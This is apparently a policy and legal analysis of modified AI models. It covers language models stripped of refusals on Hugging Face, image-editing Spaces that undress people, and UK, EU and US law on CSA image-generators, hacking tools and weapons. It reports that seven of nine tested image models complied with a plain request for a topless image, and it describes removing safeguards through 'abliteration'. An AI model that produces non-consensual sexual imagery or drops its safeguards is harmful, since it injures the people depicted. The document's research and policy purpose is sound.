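The policy is harder to apply to language models stripped of their safeguards, because its rule on cyberattacks depends on what a model was designed to do. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, that the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July 2026. That is about 0.2 per cent of all its models. The figure is not comparable with 10a Labs' earlier count of originals, because it includes any repackaged copies that carry the tags and leaves out stripped models that do not.

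In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled, in the model's name, as abliterated for offensive hacking. The uploader's other models with refusals removed stayed up, including a second version of GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. That rate is in line with Anthropic's results from its own edit of GLM-5.3.

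A rule about stated purpose could explain why Hugging Face removed the first model and not the second, but it doesn't explain why the platform left up models from other uploaders that Stokel-Walker found openly advertising a use in attacks. The page for one of these, another GLM-5.3 derivative, described it as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers claimed to have tested it on producing working ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not respond when the newsletter asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

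"Offensive" is an ambiguous label. Companies hire testers to break into their own systems, and the testers call this work offensive security. GitHub allows material for research into malware and software flaws, assumes that people mean well by it, and restricts access only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. Hugging Face could defend a similar rule for models, but it would then need another reason for the October removal. Uploaders who learn that only the label matters can also change it to avoid removal.

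People disagree about whether removing a model's refusals is itself designing for harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, a program that removes them, and calls the refusals censorship. He told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), he also said that most of the demand comes from legitimate research.

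Defenders do run into refusals, as Hugging Face did with commercial models after the July intrusion. The company solved the problem by using an unmodified copy of GLM-5.2. In CAISI's tests, that model did not refuse to build attacks when the request stated no malicious purpose. Security staff may therefore need models with their refusals removed less often than the makers of those models suggest.

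Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that models stripped of their safeguards help professionals investigate flaws, but he objects to distributing them without restriction. He argues that although a determined criminal could remove a model's safeguards privately, offering the result to everyone is different.

How much this difference matters depends on the model's size. A ready-made stripped copy of a large model such as GLM-5.3 saves an attacker real money and effort. Small models are easy to run at home but also easy to strip, so deleting hosted copies would mainly affect people who lack the skill or patience to strip the models themselves. These may be most of the people who download them.

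Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, goes further than Woodward. Stokel-Walker reports that Flick doubts the benefits of stripped models outweigh the risks, since whoever releases one loses control of it. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish how refusals can be removed, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". Arditi would like researchers to look for ways to customise a model without removing nearly all of its safeguards.

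Platforms could also compromise by restricting downloads of stripped models instead of removing them. The uploader whose model Hugging Face removed in October already requires users to accept conditions before downloading the other stripped GLM-5.3. A platform could require this for every stripped model, or ask users to identify themselves. That would discourage some casual users and leave a record of who downloaded the model, though not of what they did with it.

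### The AI Forensics study of image tools

The best evidence on Spaces, Hugging Face's hosted demonstrations, comes from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms. In June 2026 its researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 per task. They then used a language model to read the source code of the nearly 500 that output images or video. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that only 3 per cent showed any sign of checking the finished images. None checked the user's request or uploaded picture.

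The missing filters matter because most of the models tested will undress a person on request. The researchers took the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word request for a topless version, without trying to trick the model. Seven of the nine complied. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) notes that mainstream services such as Gemini and ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind.

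The team chose nine prominent models, which is too small and selective a sample to estimate a percentage for the whole site. The study did not establish how many of the seven were modified models, and some may have been able to undress people when their developers released them. The result is therefore evidence of what Hugging Face lets people use on its pages, and only indirectly of what downstream modifiers have added.

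The researchers also put up their own image-editing Spaces to learn what visitors ask for. For a week, these Spaces recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, and 73 per cent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7 per cent, or roughly 50, targeted a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of requests concerned a recognisable person such as a celebrity.

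Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. But it could also be too high. A user who got an error message may have reworded the request, which would then count as a new one, and people whose requests other services refuse are more likely to end up on a site like this one. Another AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked only part of its work by hand. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Still, no plausible correction would make this kind of use rare.

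Hugging Face's answer is known mostly at second hand, through a letter to the company from Senator Maggie Hassan that cites reporting by WIRED (Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, 2026). According to the letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Hassan asked the company to say by 20 August what it had tried, how many such tools it had found and how many it had removed. It is unclear whether the company replied.

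AI Forensics disputed the technical point in August. Spaces run whatever code their makers write, so a single filter for all of them may indeed be impractical. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) proposed testing the Spaces from outside instead. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83 per cent used Gradio, a framework that usually lets other programs send requests automatically. The researchers' system gives a Space a test picture, then checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches the original. It checks the face because a nude image that resembles no real person is not a non-consensual one. The system found several Spaces that could undress arbitrary people.

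The two sides are partly discussing different measures, and both may be right. Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that their approach is not foolproof. Someone has to set an arbitrary threshold for how alike two faces must be. The system would miss a tool that generates images of a celebrity from a name alone. Some users in the experiment also asked for degrading pictures in which the woman stayed dressed, which a nudity detector may not flag. The researchers did not publish an error rate. But a first filter that misses some cases can still be worth running on a few hundred popular tools, and this one would not depend on how a maker describes a Space.

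App stores have a similar difficulty with labels. Apple and Google have begun to remove apps marketed for undressing people. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) audited face-swap apps that can serve both harmless and sexual purposes, and found most of them unsafe.

Removing a Space takes the tool away from people who cannot run a model themselves, who are probably the largest group. But anyone with a suitable computer can still download the model's weights unless Hugging Face also deletes them from its site.

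### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai, which hosted most of the deepfake variants in the Oxford study, did delete the weights. It had long let users post models of real people while forbidding sexual images of them. That rule was nearly impossible to enforce, because users could download an adapter and make the images on their own computers. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people, including those not intended for sexual use.

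The new rule is crude and also removed harmless models made for parody or fan art. But it is much easier to apply, because moderators no longer have to guess what users will do with an adapter. They only need to establish that it depicts a real person, which uploaders who want downloads usually have to disclose.

404 Media reported that at least 50,000 models disappeared from Civitai, so the 5,000 or so that resurfaced on Hugging Face are at most about a tenth of them. Nobody knows what became of the rest, though some may be on smaller sites or in private collections. The ban probably made the models harder for casual browsers to find, which is of some benefit because a typical variant depends on a well-known site for its audience.

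Hugging Face was slower to act. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found AI models of teenage celebrities on the platform. The newsletter sent the company the models' web addresses in July 2025, and Hugging Face then removed some but not all of them. A single archive of this kind tests whether a platform will enforce its policy against models that someone else has already found.

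Payment companies could influence Civitai because it sold subscriptions and credits to the people who used the models. Hugging Face earns its money mainly from businesses, so card processors have less influence over it. Pressure from its customers and owners may matter more. Nvidia, the chipmaker, has announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker describes the purchase as complete, but it is unclear whether the sale has closed. A company as large as Nvidia has more to lose from a scandal and more money for moderation. It also sells the processors on which people run open-weight models, so it benefits when a wide range of models is available. Nothing yet shows how the sale will affect Hugging Face's content policy.

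### When is a model file illegal content?

Three laws already require platforms to take down certain material that users upload. Lawmakers wrote all three mainly with posts, pictures and videos in mind.

| Law | What triggers removal | Time allowed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The host learns of illegal content, usually from a notice | "Expeditiously" | Up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |
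| UK Online Safety Act | The service becomes aware of illegal content | "Swiftly" | Up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| US Take It Down Act | The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a valid request | 48 hours | Civil penalties, which the Federal Trade Commission seeks |

Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for what users store if it does not know the material is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. A notice counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal analysis. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users upload, so Hugging Face does not have to search its three million models for adapters that generate the likeness of private individuals.

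The Act defines illegal content broadly, as any information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. A file of weights is plausibly information, but the Act does not itself make anything illegal, so another law has to forbid the file or what the uploader does with it. Under the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women, member states have until June 2027 to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then publishing them. The directive concerns the images, while an adapter that could produce them is a tool for a possible crime. It is uncertain whether that ties the adapter closely enough to an illegal activity for it to count as illegal content.

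The case against a finished undressing tool is stronger than the case against a bare adapter, because the EU's ban on nudification systems now applies to the tool. Anyone can try a Space that undresses people on request, so a regulator would find it easier to show a breach. In practice, a notice is most likely to succeed when the page displays explicit samples of an identifiable person, because the host can see the problem at once.

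Officials have begun to test how far these powers go. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that, after the AI Forensics study, France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service Pharos, and Arcom, France's platform regulator. It is not clear what any of them has done since.

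Britain's Online Safety Act applies to services that let users share content with one another, including foreign services with a significant number of British users. It defines content to include "data of any description", so a model file counts as content more clearly than it does in the EU. The file is illegal content only if possessing or distributing it amounts to an offence that the Act covers. An ordinary language model stripped of its safeguards would probably not meet that test, since owning one is not an offence in itself.

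A CSA image-generator is much more likely to meet it, because the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes possessing one an offence, although hosts that do not know what they are storing are exempt. The Online Safety Act also requires services to do more than respond to complaints: they must assess the risk that illegal content will appear and take proportionate steps to reduce it. If Ofcom, the regulator, treated image-generators as illegal content, it could ask a platform what it does to find them, and a platform that only waited for reports would have a weak answer.

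The US law has the shortest deadline and the narrowest scope. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms that mainly host user-generated content to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including realistic AI fakes, within 48 hours. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies in that time. The law's definition of a platform is broad enough to include model-sharing sites, but it is not certain that Congress meant to cover them.

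The larger obstacle is that the Act covers a "visual depiction", and a file of weights produces one only when someone runs it. A woman who finds an adapter made to generate images of her on such a site could use the Act to have an explicit sample image taken down within two days. The Act would not give her a right to have the adapter itself removed, and anyone who had downloaded it could still make more images.

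## When is it a crime to make or possess a modified model?

Most criminal law on this kind of abuse covers images, as the Take It Down Act does. Britain makes it a crime to create an indecent image of a child, or a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. Other laws punish a harmful act, such as breaking into a computer, whatever software the intruder used. Fewer laws punish people for making or possessing a tool, even if nobody has used it.

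These differences determine when a private modification becomes a crime. Suppose a man finishes training an adapter on Monday and generates his first abuse image with it on Tuesday. If the law covers only images, police who search his home on Monday evening cannot charge him over the adapter, though they may find illegal pictures in his training data. If he trains adapters for other people and never generates a picture himself, prosecutors would have to treat him as an accomplice. In England that generally means proving he intended to help someone commit a crime, or believed someone would commit one with his help.

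The UK government cited this gap as its reason for creating a new offence. Offenders were training general models on large collections of abuse imagery, or on the likeness of a particular child, and making significant profits by selling the results. It was already illegal to make or possess the images, but not the models. Under section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the man in this example would commit a crime on Monday.

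### What section 72 prohibits

Section 72 adds sections 46A to 46C to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. According to the text on the UK government's legislation website, it is an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSA images or in facilitating their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a CSA image-generator. The images include photographs, realistic fakes and some drawings.

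A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. An adapter is information in electronic form, so British prosecutors avoid the question, raised by the EU's nudification ban, of whether an adapter is a "system". A website that generates images at its customers' request is a service, so its operator can commit the offence without sharing the weights. The Act has no exception for private use and no training-compute threshold, so even a small adapter that never leaves its maker's computer can be illegal.

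The maximum sentence is five years' imprisonment. An offender who receives at least 12 months must also comply with the notification rules known as the sex offenders' register.

Two defences protect people who come to have such a file innocently. The first applies to a charge of possession, and is that the person never asked for the file and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The second applies to a charge of possessing, supplying or offering the file, and is that the person did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. The Act requires the defendant to "prove" these things, which in English law usually means showing that they are probably true. Neither defence is available to someone charged with making or adapting the file.

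Further defences cover work to prevent, detect or investigate crime anywhere in the world, the functions of the intelligence services, and Ofcom's work on online safety. The power to authorise testers, discussed earlier, is separate from these defences.

The offence also applies to some acts abroad. A British national or a company formed under UK law can be guilty in England of training an adapter for abuse images in another country, even if it is legal there. A foreign citizen who lives in another country and does the same there commits no offence under section 72. When a company is guilty, a director or manager is guilty too if they consented to the offence or connived at it, but not if they were only careless.

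Section 72 was not in force when the Act became law in April. Under the Act's commencement provision, it takes effect on a date that ministers set by regulations. A late-August copy of the Act on the UK government's site still marked the section as "prospective", and it is unclear whether ministers have set a date since. No prosecution under the section is publicly known, and no one can be prosecuted under it for anything they did before it takes effect. But possession continues for as long as someone keeps the file, so a person who trained a model in 2025 and still has it when the section takes effect could be guilty of possessing it.

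### Four people and one adapter

Suppose section 72 is in force and a man in Leeds trains an adapter on abuse images. He is guilty as soon as he has adapted the model, even if he never generates a picture or shows the file to anyone. His training data makes his purpose easy to prove, and possessing that data is itself a crime. His purpose would be harder to prove if he had used holiday photographs of a neighbour's child. An adapter trained on those could have an innocent use, such as making a birthday card, so prosecutors would need other evidence, such as his messages or the name he gave the file.

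Another man downloads the adapter from a forum that openly advertises its purpose. He now possesses a CSA image-generator and can hardly claim that he had no cause to suspect it. Someone who downloaded it in a bundle of several hundred neutrally named adapters would have a much better defence, but would lose it if they discovered what the file was and kept it. A member of a chat group who receives the file without asking for it has to get rid of it within a reasonable time, which the Act does not define.

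The platform hosting the adapter is exempt if it did not know what the file was when an independent user uploaded it, and promptly removes the file or blocks access once it knows. If the platform ignores a clear notice, it risks prosecution for possessing and supplying the adapter, as does any director who agreed to leave it up. A vague complaint may not be enough for the platform to know what the file is. But if the page includes a child's name and hints of sexual use, staff can recognise the problem and remove the file without running it.

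This exemption covers storing a user's information. If a platform also runs the model on its own servers, as Hugging Face does with Spaces, it is less clear that the exemption would protect that part of the service. Someone who runs a site to help offenders faces a separate new offence of carrying out internet activity with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. The UK government says this activity can include writing code or controlling access to a site.

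The company that released the original image model has the strongest position of the four. It made the model to draw whatever users asked for. It could foresee that some would ask for abuse images, but it did not make the model for that use, so it needs none of the defences.

### A pornography model that can also produce CSAM

The distinction is harder to draw when a model's lawful purpose is close to the prohibited one. Suppose someone fine-tunes an image model on legal adult pornography. Because the base model can also draw children, the fine-tuned model can produce CSAM. Whether it counts as a CSA image-generator depends on whether "made or adapted for use" refers to what the model can do or to what its maker intended.

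The wording favours a test of purpose over one of capability. If capability were enough, it could be illegal to own almost any powerful image model. An older English statute, the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, supports this reading. It defines an offensive weapon as an article made or adapted for use for causing injury, or one that the person carrying it intends to use in that way. Courts treat a flick knife as made for causing injury but not a kitchen knife, however sharp, so a prosecutor has to prove that the person carrying a kitchen knife intended to injure someone with it.

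Section 72 repeats the words about making and adapting but leaves out the carrier's intention. If courts follow the comparison, a man who downloads an ordinary pornography model to make abuse images does not yet commit the possession offence, since nobody made or adapted the model for that purpose. He commits a different crime when he generates an image. But if he first changes the model to make it better at producing such images, he adapts it and section 72 applies.

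A publisher might try to exploit this by training a model on pictures of adults who look very young and describing it in hints that its intended customers understand. A jury could infer the publisher's purpose from the training data, the sample images and the marketing, even if the page carried a warning against illegal use. A publisher who did none of this but knew that a few customers misused the model would be much harder to convict.

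The word "facilitating" extends the offence to components that cannot produce an illegal image on their own. An adapter that helps a model draw nude bodies could facilitate CSAM when someone combines it with other files. It would still count as a CSA image-generator only if its maker made it for that use, so the offence should not cover every adapter for adult images.

The UK government states in a factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically to make CSAM. The Act contains no exemption for developers, and the words "optimise" and "specifically" do not appear in the offence. The government is probably right that the offence does not cover companies that release general models, but courts are not bound by the factsheet. An AI developer that discovered a profitable group of customers making abuse images, and then tuned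 its model to serve them better, could still be guilty.

### Instructions for making a model

A person can help others modify a model by sharing instructions instead of the model itself. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found guides circulating among offenders, including one on training models with a personal collection of abuse images. English law already punished possession of advice or guidance on sexually abusing children, under section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015. But that offence excluded computer-made images that look like photographs, so a guide to making CSAM with AI could fall outside it.

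The Crime and Policing Act closes this gap by extending section 69 to realistic fakes and prohibited drawings. A person can therefore commit an offence by keeping a guide to making AI abuse images, even if they have no model and never follow the instructions. A general tutorial on fine-tuning is still legal because it gives no advice about abusing children. In the Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the minister said the government would also extend the section 69 offence to Scotland, where it had not applied.

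If someone trains a language model on such guides and it then gives the same advice in different words, a prosecutor might argue that the weights contain the advice, but no court has ruled on that argument. It is stronger if the model reproduces a guide almost word for word than if it merely answers questions after someone has removed its refusals.

### Why an American court protected private possession

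The United States has no federal equivalent of section 72, and its constitution may limit Congress's power to create one. The case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, shows the difficulty. Prosecutors allege that he installed Stable Diffusion on his own laptop, added components that enabled it to depict genitalia, and generated hundreds of images of young children. They also allege that he sent such images to a minor on Instagram.

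Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the decision of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. The indictment charges Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16, and possessing them. The components added to the model are part of the evidence, but no charge concerns the act of modifying it. On 25 August 2026 the court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, and the other three charges remain.

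When the Justice Department announced the case, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". The constitutional position is more complicated, because the Supreme Court has treated images of real children differently from invented ones:

| Supreme Court case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) | A state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home |
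| *New York v. Ferber* (1982) | Sexual images of real children have no free-speech protection, whether or not they are obscene |
| *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) | A state can punish possession of such images even at home, in order to protect the children in them |
| *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | The reasons for that rule do not cover images made without real children |

In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law that covers obscene images of minors, even if the child does not exist. Prosecutors charged Anderegg under it, and they concede that his images depict no actual child. The appeals court decided that obscene images of invented children, kept at home, were closer to the films in *Stanley* than to the photographs in *Osborne*.

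The government had argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, and that banning them would shrink the market for real abuse material. It also argued that investigators could no longer easily tell real images from generated ones. The court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002. That decision left room for the government to present evidence of a stronger and more direct link between virtual images and abuse, but the government had offered none, and the judges' own review of the research was inconclusive.

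Technical change has made the last argument much stronger than in 2002, when few people could have mistaken a computer-generated child for a real one. Two of the three judges wrote separately that guidance from the Supreme Court would help. It is unclear whether the government has asked the Court to take the case.

In *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, the child-protection group PACT argues instead that image models learn from existing pictures, so the images they generate derive from those pictures. This argument is strongest when the training data included photographs of real abuse. But *Osborne* rested on harm to the child whose abuse the image recorded. A generated picture of no particular child does not record such abuse, so a court would need a new reason to extend the rule to it.

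The ruling gives users limited protection. Generating an image can count as production, and Anderegg still faces that charge. Someone who downloads an image can be guilty of receiving it. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit appeals court rejected a free-speech challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children, because obscenity is unprotected whether the children are real or fictional. In 2002, the Supreme Court also did not rule on altered pictures of identifiable children, observing that they are closer to real abuse images because they affect a real child's interests. Images from an adapter trained on a known victim would probably fall into this category.

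If Congress copied section 72, a defendant could argue that it makes no sense to punish him for keeping a tool when he may lawfully keep its output at home. Prosecutors could answer that he has no established right to produce the images, and that many other people could use the tool. A law limited to models that reproduce real children or were trained on real abuse images would be easier to defend. Tennessee already has a broader law, which since July 2025 has made it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM. Defendants may well challenge that law on the same grounds as Anderegg.

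### The EU's revised directive and Britain's nudification offence

In June 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a revised directive that would make tools for CSAM illegal throughout the EU. The Star's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026) reported that anyone who designs or adapts an AI system to produce such material, or who acquires, possesses or distributes one, will face up to two years in prison. The IWF (2026) described the new offence as a minimum standard, which leaves countries free to adopt stricter rules.

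Lenaers (2026), who led the negotiations for the Parliament, writes in *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online* that the directive targets "intent and design" and leaves general-purpose and open AI technologies alone. Lenaers describes the prohibited systems as ones built or adapted for the "explicit purpose" of generating abuse material. If national laws required an explicit purpose, the publisher who relied on hints could have a better defence in some EU countries than in Britain. Much will depend on how each country words its offence, including whether it treats an adapter on its own as a system.

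The directive's new offences also include producing, possessing and disseminating instruction manuals, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). ALDE Party's *Justice for victims as EU takes steps to end child sexual abuse* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at two years.

Some countries may not have these tool offences in national law until late 2029 or later. EPP Group's *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire* announced that the Parliament's civil liberties committee would endorse the deal in November 2026. Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* reports that national governments will have three years to change their criminal codes once the directive is final.

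Neither the directive nor section 72 helps the woman whose former colleague trained an adapter on her photographs, because she is an adult. Britain has a separate new offence for nudification tools, which the government's summary of the Crime and Policing Act describes as making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply them. The summary does not mention possession, so a man who trains such a tool at home could be guilty, but someone who downloads and keeps one apparently would not be until he makes an image. It is also uncertain whether an adapter that only reproduces a woman's face would count as a nudification tool.

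| Law | Making or adapting the tool | Possessing it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK section 72 | Crime | Crime | Passed in April; not in force in late August |
| UK offence on nudification tools | Crime | Apparently no offence | Passed in April |
| EU child sexual abuse directive | Crime | Crime | Agreed in June; national laws to follow |
| Tennessee's law on CSAM software | Crime | Crime | In force since July 2025 |
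| US federal law | No specific offence | No specific offence | Possession ruling in Anderegg, August 2026 |

### Models modified for hacking

Parliament could write section 72 without an intent requirement for possession because nobody outside law enforcement and testing has a good reason to make CSAM. Hacking tools are different because security testers also need them.

Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, whether it is a crime to make, supply or obtain a hacking tool depends on the person's state of mind. It is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an "article" intending it to be used for a computer offence, such as gaining unauthorised access. It is also a crime to supply an article believing it is likely to be used that way, or to obtain one in order to commit such an offence or to supply it for that purpose. An article includes a program or data in electronic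 form, so it can include model weights. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

A man who fine-tunes GLM-5.3 to break into companies without their permission is guilty as soon as he adapts the model, even before he attempts an attack. A security tester who makes an identical model to examine a client's network with the client's consent commits no offence. Someone who removes the model's refusals out of curiosity, with no plan to use it against anybody, is probably innocent too. Possession alone is not an offence under section 3A, so police who find a model with its refusals removed on a laptop have to prove why its owner made or obtained it.

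An uploader presents a different problem, because the offence of supplying requires only a belief that criminal use is "likely". Suppose 10,000 people download a model and each has a one in 1,000 chance of using it for a computer crime. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995 per cent

Any particular download is 99.9 per cent likely to be harmless. A test of whether a file is "likely" to be used for crime would therefore cover hardly any popular security tools if applied to each person who receives a copy, but almost all of them if applied to the file as a whole. Guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales avoids both extremes by having them consider, among other things, whether the article was developed solely for crime and whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes. The makers of the GLM-5.3 derivative who claimed to have tested it on ransomware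 have given prosecutors more evidence than an uploader who simply calls a model "uncensored".

Section 3A has an international counterpart in Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime. Article 6 requires countries to punish people who produce, distribute or possess a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes, if they intend someone to use it for such a crime. The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise. They rejected limiting the article to tools with no lawful use, because that would have made the offence too hard to prove, and they also rejected covering every tool that criminals might use.

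The word "primarily" in Article 6 is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. A language model trained to attack software can usually still write letters, translate and repair code, so whoever trained it can plausibly deny that crime is its primary purpose. An adapter trained only on building attacks is easier to describe as a hacking tool, although a security company could have trained the same one. Article 6 also excludes authorised testing and the protection of computer systems.

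Countries can opt out of most of Article 6, but not its rule on trading in passwords and similar access data. The United States opted out for tools designed to damage data or disrupt systems, and its main computer crime statute contains no general offence of making a hacking program. American prosecutors usually have to connect a toolmaker to a customer's crime through conspiracy or aiding and abetting. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that the German offence covers a program only if its maker developed or altered it for crime, not merely because criminals could use it. This is close to the most natural reading of section 72.

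### Models modified for weapons

Biological weapons laws carry far heavier sentences, up to life imprisonment in both Britain and the US, but are less likely to apply to a model. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 bans developing or possessing biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The main US statute covers biological agents, toxins and delivery systems intended for use as weapons. A language model that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous is neither a pathogen nor a means of delivering one.

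A person who trained such a model could still be guilty of helping others commit a crime. A US law prohibits distributing information on how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the distributor intends it to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. This could apply to someone who sends a modified model to a terrorist group. It would be hard to use against someone who uploads the model for anyone to download and knows nothing about the people who do, even if the danger is easy to foresee.

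Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to do anything to prepare for an act of terrorism that one intends to commit or help another person commit. Training a model could count as preparation, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it a crime to possess an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. Neither offence requires a working weapon, but both require evidence of a connection to terrorism. A hobbyist who restores dangerous biological knowledge to a filtered model and publishes the result without a terrorist purpose may commit neither offence.

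Requiring intent protects legitimate scientists, because a model that helps design a vaccine may need much of the knowledge that an attacker would want. It also means that the law treats reckless and careful publishers much the same, unless a country has a separate offence of releasing dangerous information. A reckless publisher could still give an attacker the capability without intending any harm.

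### Is it reasonable to punish someone for a file?

One objection to section 72 is that people cannot tell in advance which models are illegal. The section doesn't list prohibited features or set a test that a hobbyist could run, and "facilitating" might describe a lot of ordinary software. The purpose requirement answers most of this objection, since people generally know what they are making a model for. It is less help to someone who downloads another person's model and has to judge what its maker intended. The Act gives them a defence of not knowing or having cause to suspect, but they have to prove it themselves. Parliament could have required prosecutors to prove knowledge instead, but that would have made it easier for offenders to feign ignorance.

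A deeper objection is that someone who trains a model but never generates an image has not yet hurt anybody. Weights are information, and a state that punishes people for keeping information at home comes close to punishing their thoughts, as the US Supreme Court warned in *Stanley*. But many countries already criminalize preparing for serious crimes, including possessing tools for fraud. An adapter can also hurt people before its owner uses it. If it can reproduce a known abuse victim's likeness, that person has to live with strangers being able to make new images of them at any time. This justification is strongest for files trained on real children and for people who share them. It is weaker for a private model that depicts only invented children, where US constitutional protection is also strongest.

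A university team that wants to know how offenders' models work has to possess some, and "prevention, detection or investigation of crime" may not cover a study of how image models represent the human body. The team could avoid this problem by working with police, but then the police would influence which questions it could ask. The risk is smaller for hacking models, because researchers who have permission to attack their test systems lack the criminal intent that section 3A requires. But researchers who publish the modified weights as well as their findings have to consider who is likely to use the weights.

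## Who can detect a modification made on a private device?

Police can enforce a law against adapting a model at home only if they learn that somebody has done it. Fine-tuning needs no internet connection once the base model and software are on a computer, and a short training run uses a graphics card much as a demanding video game does. Someone can therefore train an adapter at home unnoticed.

Other people can notice only what happens before or after the training, such as a download, a payment, a message or a picture.

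| Institution | What it can observe | What the law lets it do | When it first learns of a modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Download counts, public copies, abuse of its own hosted services | Enforce its licence in court | When somebody publishes or reports the modified model |
| Hosting platform | Uploaded files, descriptions and accounts | Remove files and close accounts | At upload, or later if somebody complains |
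| Company renting out computers | Customer, payment, type of machine, hours used | Suspend customers; give records to police who have legal authority | Usually when police ask about a customer |
| Payment company | Payer, payee and amount | Refuse business; report suspected money laundering | When somebody sells a model or its output |
| AI safety institute | Public models and those that developers share | Test and publish; no power over private users | When a modified model is public |
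| Hotline | Public web pages and reports from the public | Ask hosts to remove material; share lists of known images | When images or links to a model appear online |
| Police | Online forums, company records, seized devices | Search, seize and arrest | After a tip, an online investigation or a search for something else |
| UK border officers | Known abuse images on a traveller's device | Require a suspect to unlock it, under a 2026 law | When a suspect crosses the border |
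| Service where outputs appear | Posts and any messages it can read | Remove images and report them | After somebody shares an image, if at all |

### What reaches the outside world

Developers have the least direct view of modifications made on private devices. Tse and colleagues suggest that they watch for indirect signals, including abuse of similar models that companies host. If customers of a hosted image service start trying a new kind of abuse, people with a downloadable model are probably trying it too. Developers can also exchange warnings and examine modified versions that others publish. These methods may reveal a new type of misuse, but they won't identify a person who modifies a model privately.

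Hotlines mostly see images rather than the models that produce them. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the charity recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025, of which it found 4,586, about 1 per cent, to be AI-generated. The true share may be higher, because analysts cannot always recognise a realistic fake. The IWF adds realistic images to a list of hashes, the file fingerprints described earlier, which companies use to block copies. IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers* offers the same list to AI companies so they can stop customers uploading known images and videos to their tools. A hotline can still come across a model if somebody advertises it, as the IWF did when it found the page of links to models of 128 victims.

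Social networks and other services also see the output. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act* describes new British regulations that require certain services to register with the National Crime Agency and report the child abuse content they detect. Such a report can give police a user account to investigate, but they are unlikely to learn from it which model produced the picture.

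Offenders know that using online generators is riskier for them than running models on their own computers. Europol (2026), the EU's police agency, told member governments in a technical report that offenders mostly advise one another to run models only on their own machines. One dark-web board devoted to AI-generated abuse images forbids requests for online generators. The board had more than 165,000 registered accounts in March 2026, though some people may have several.

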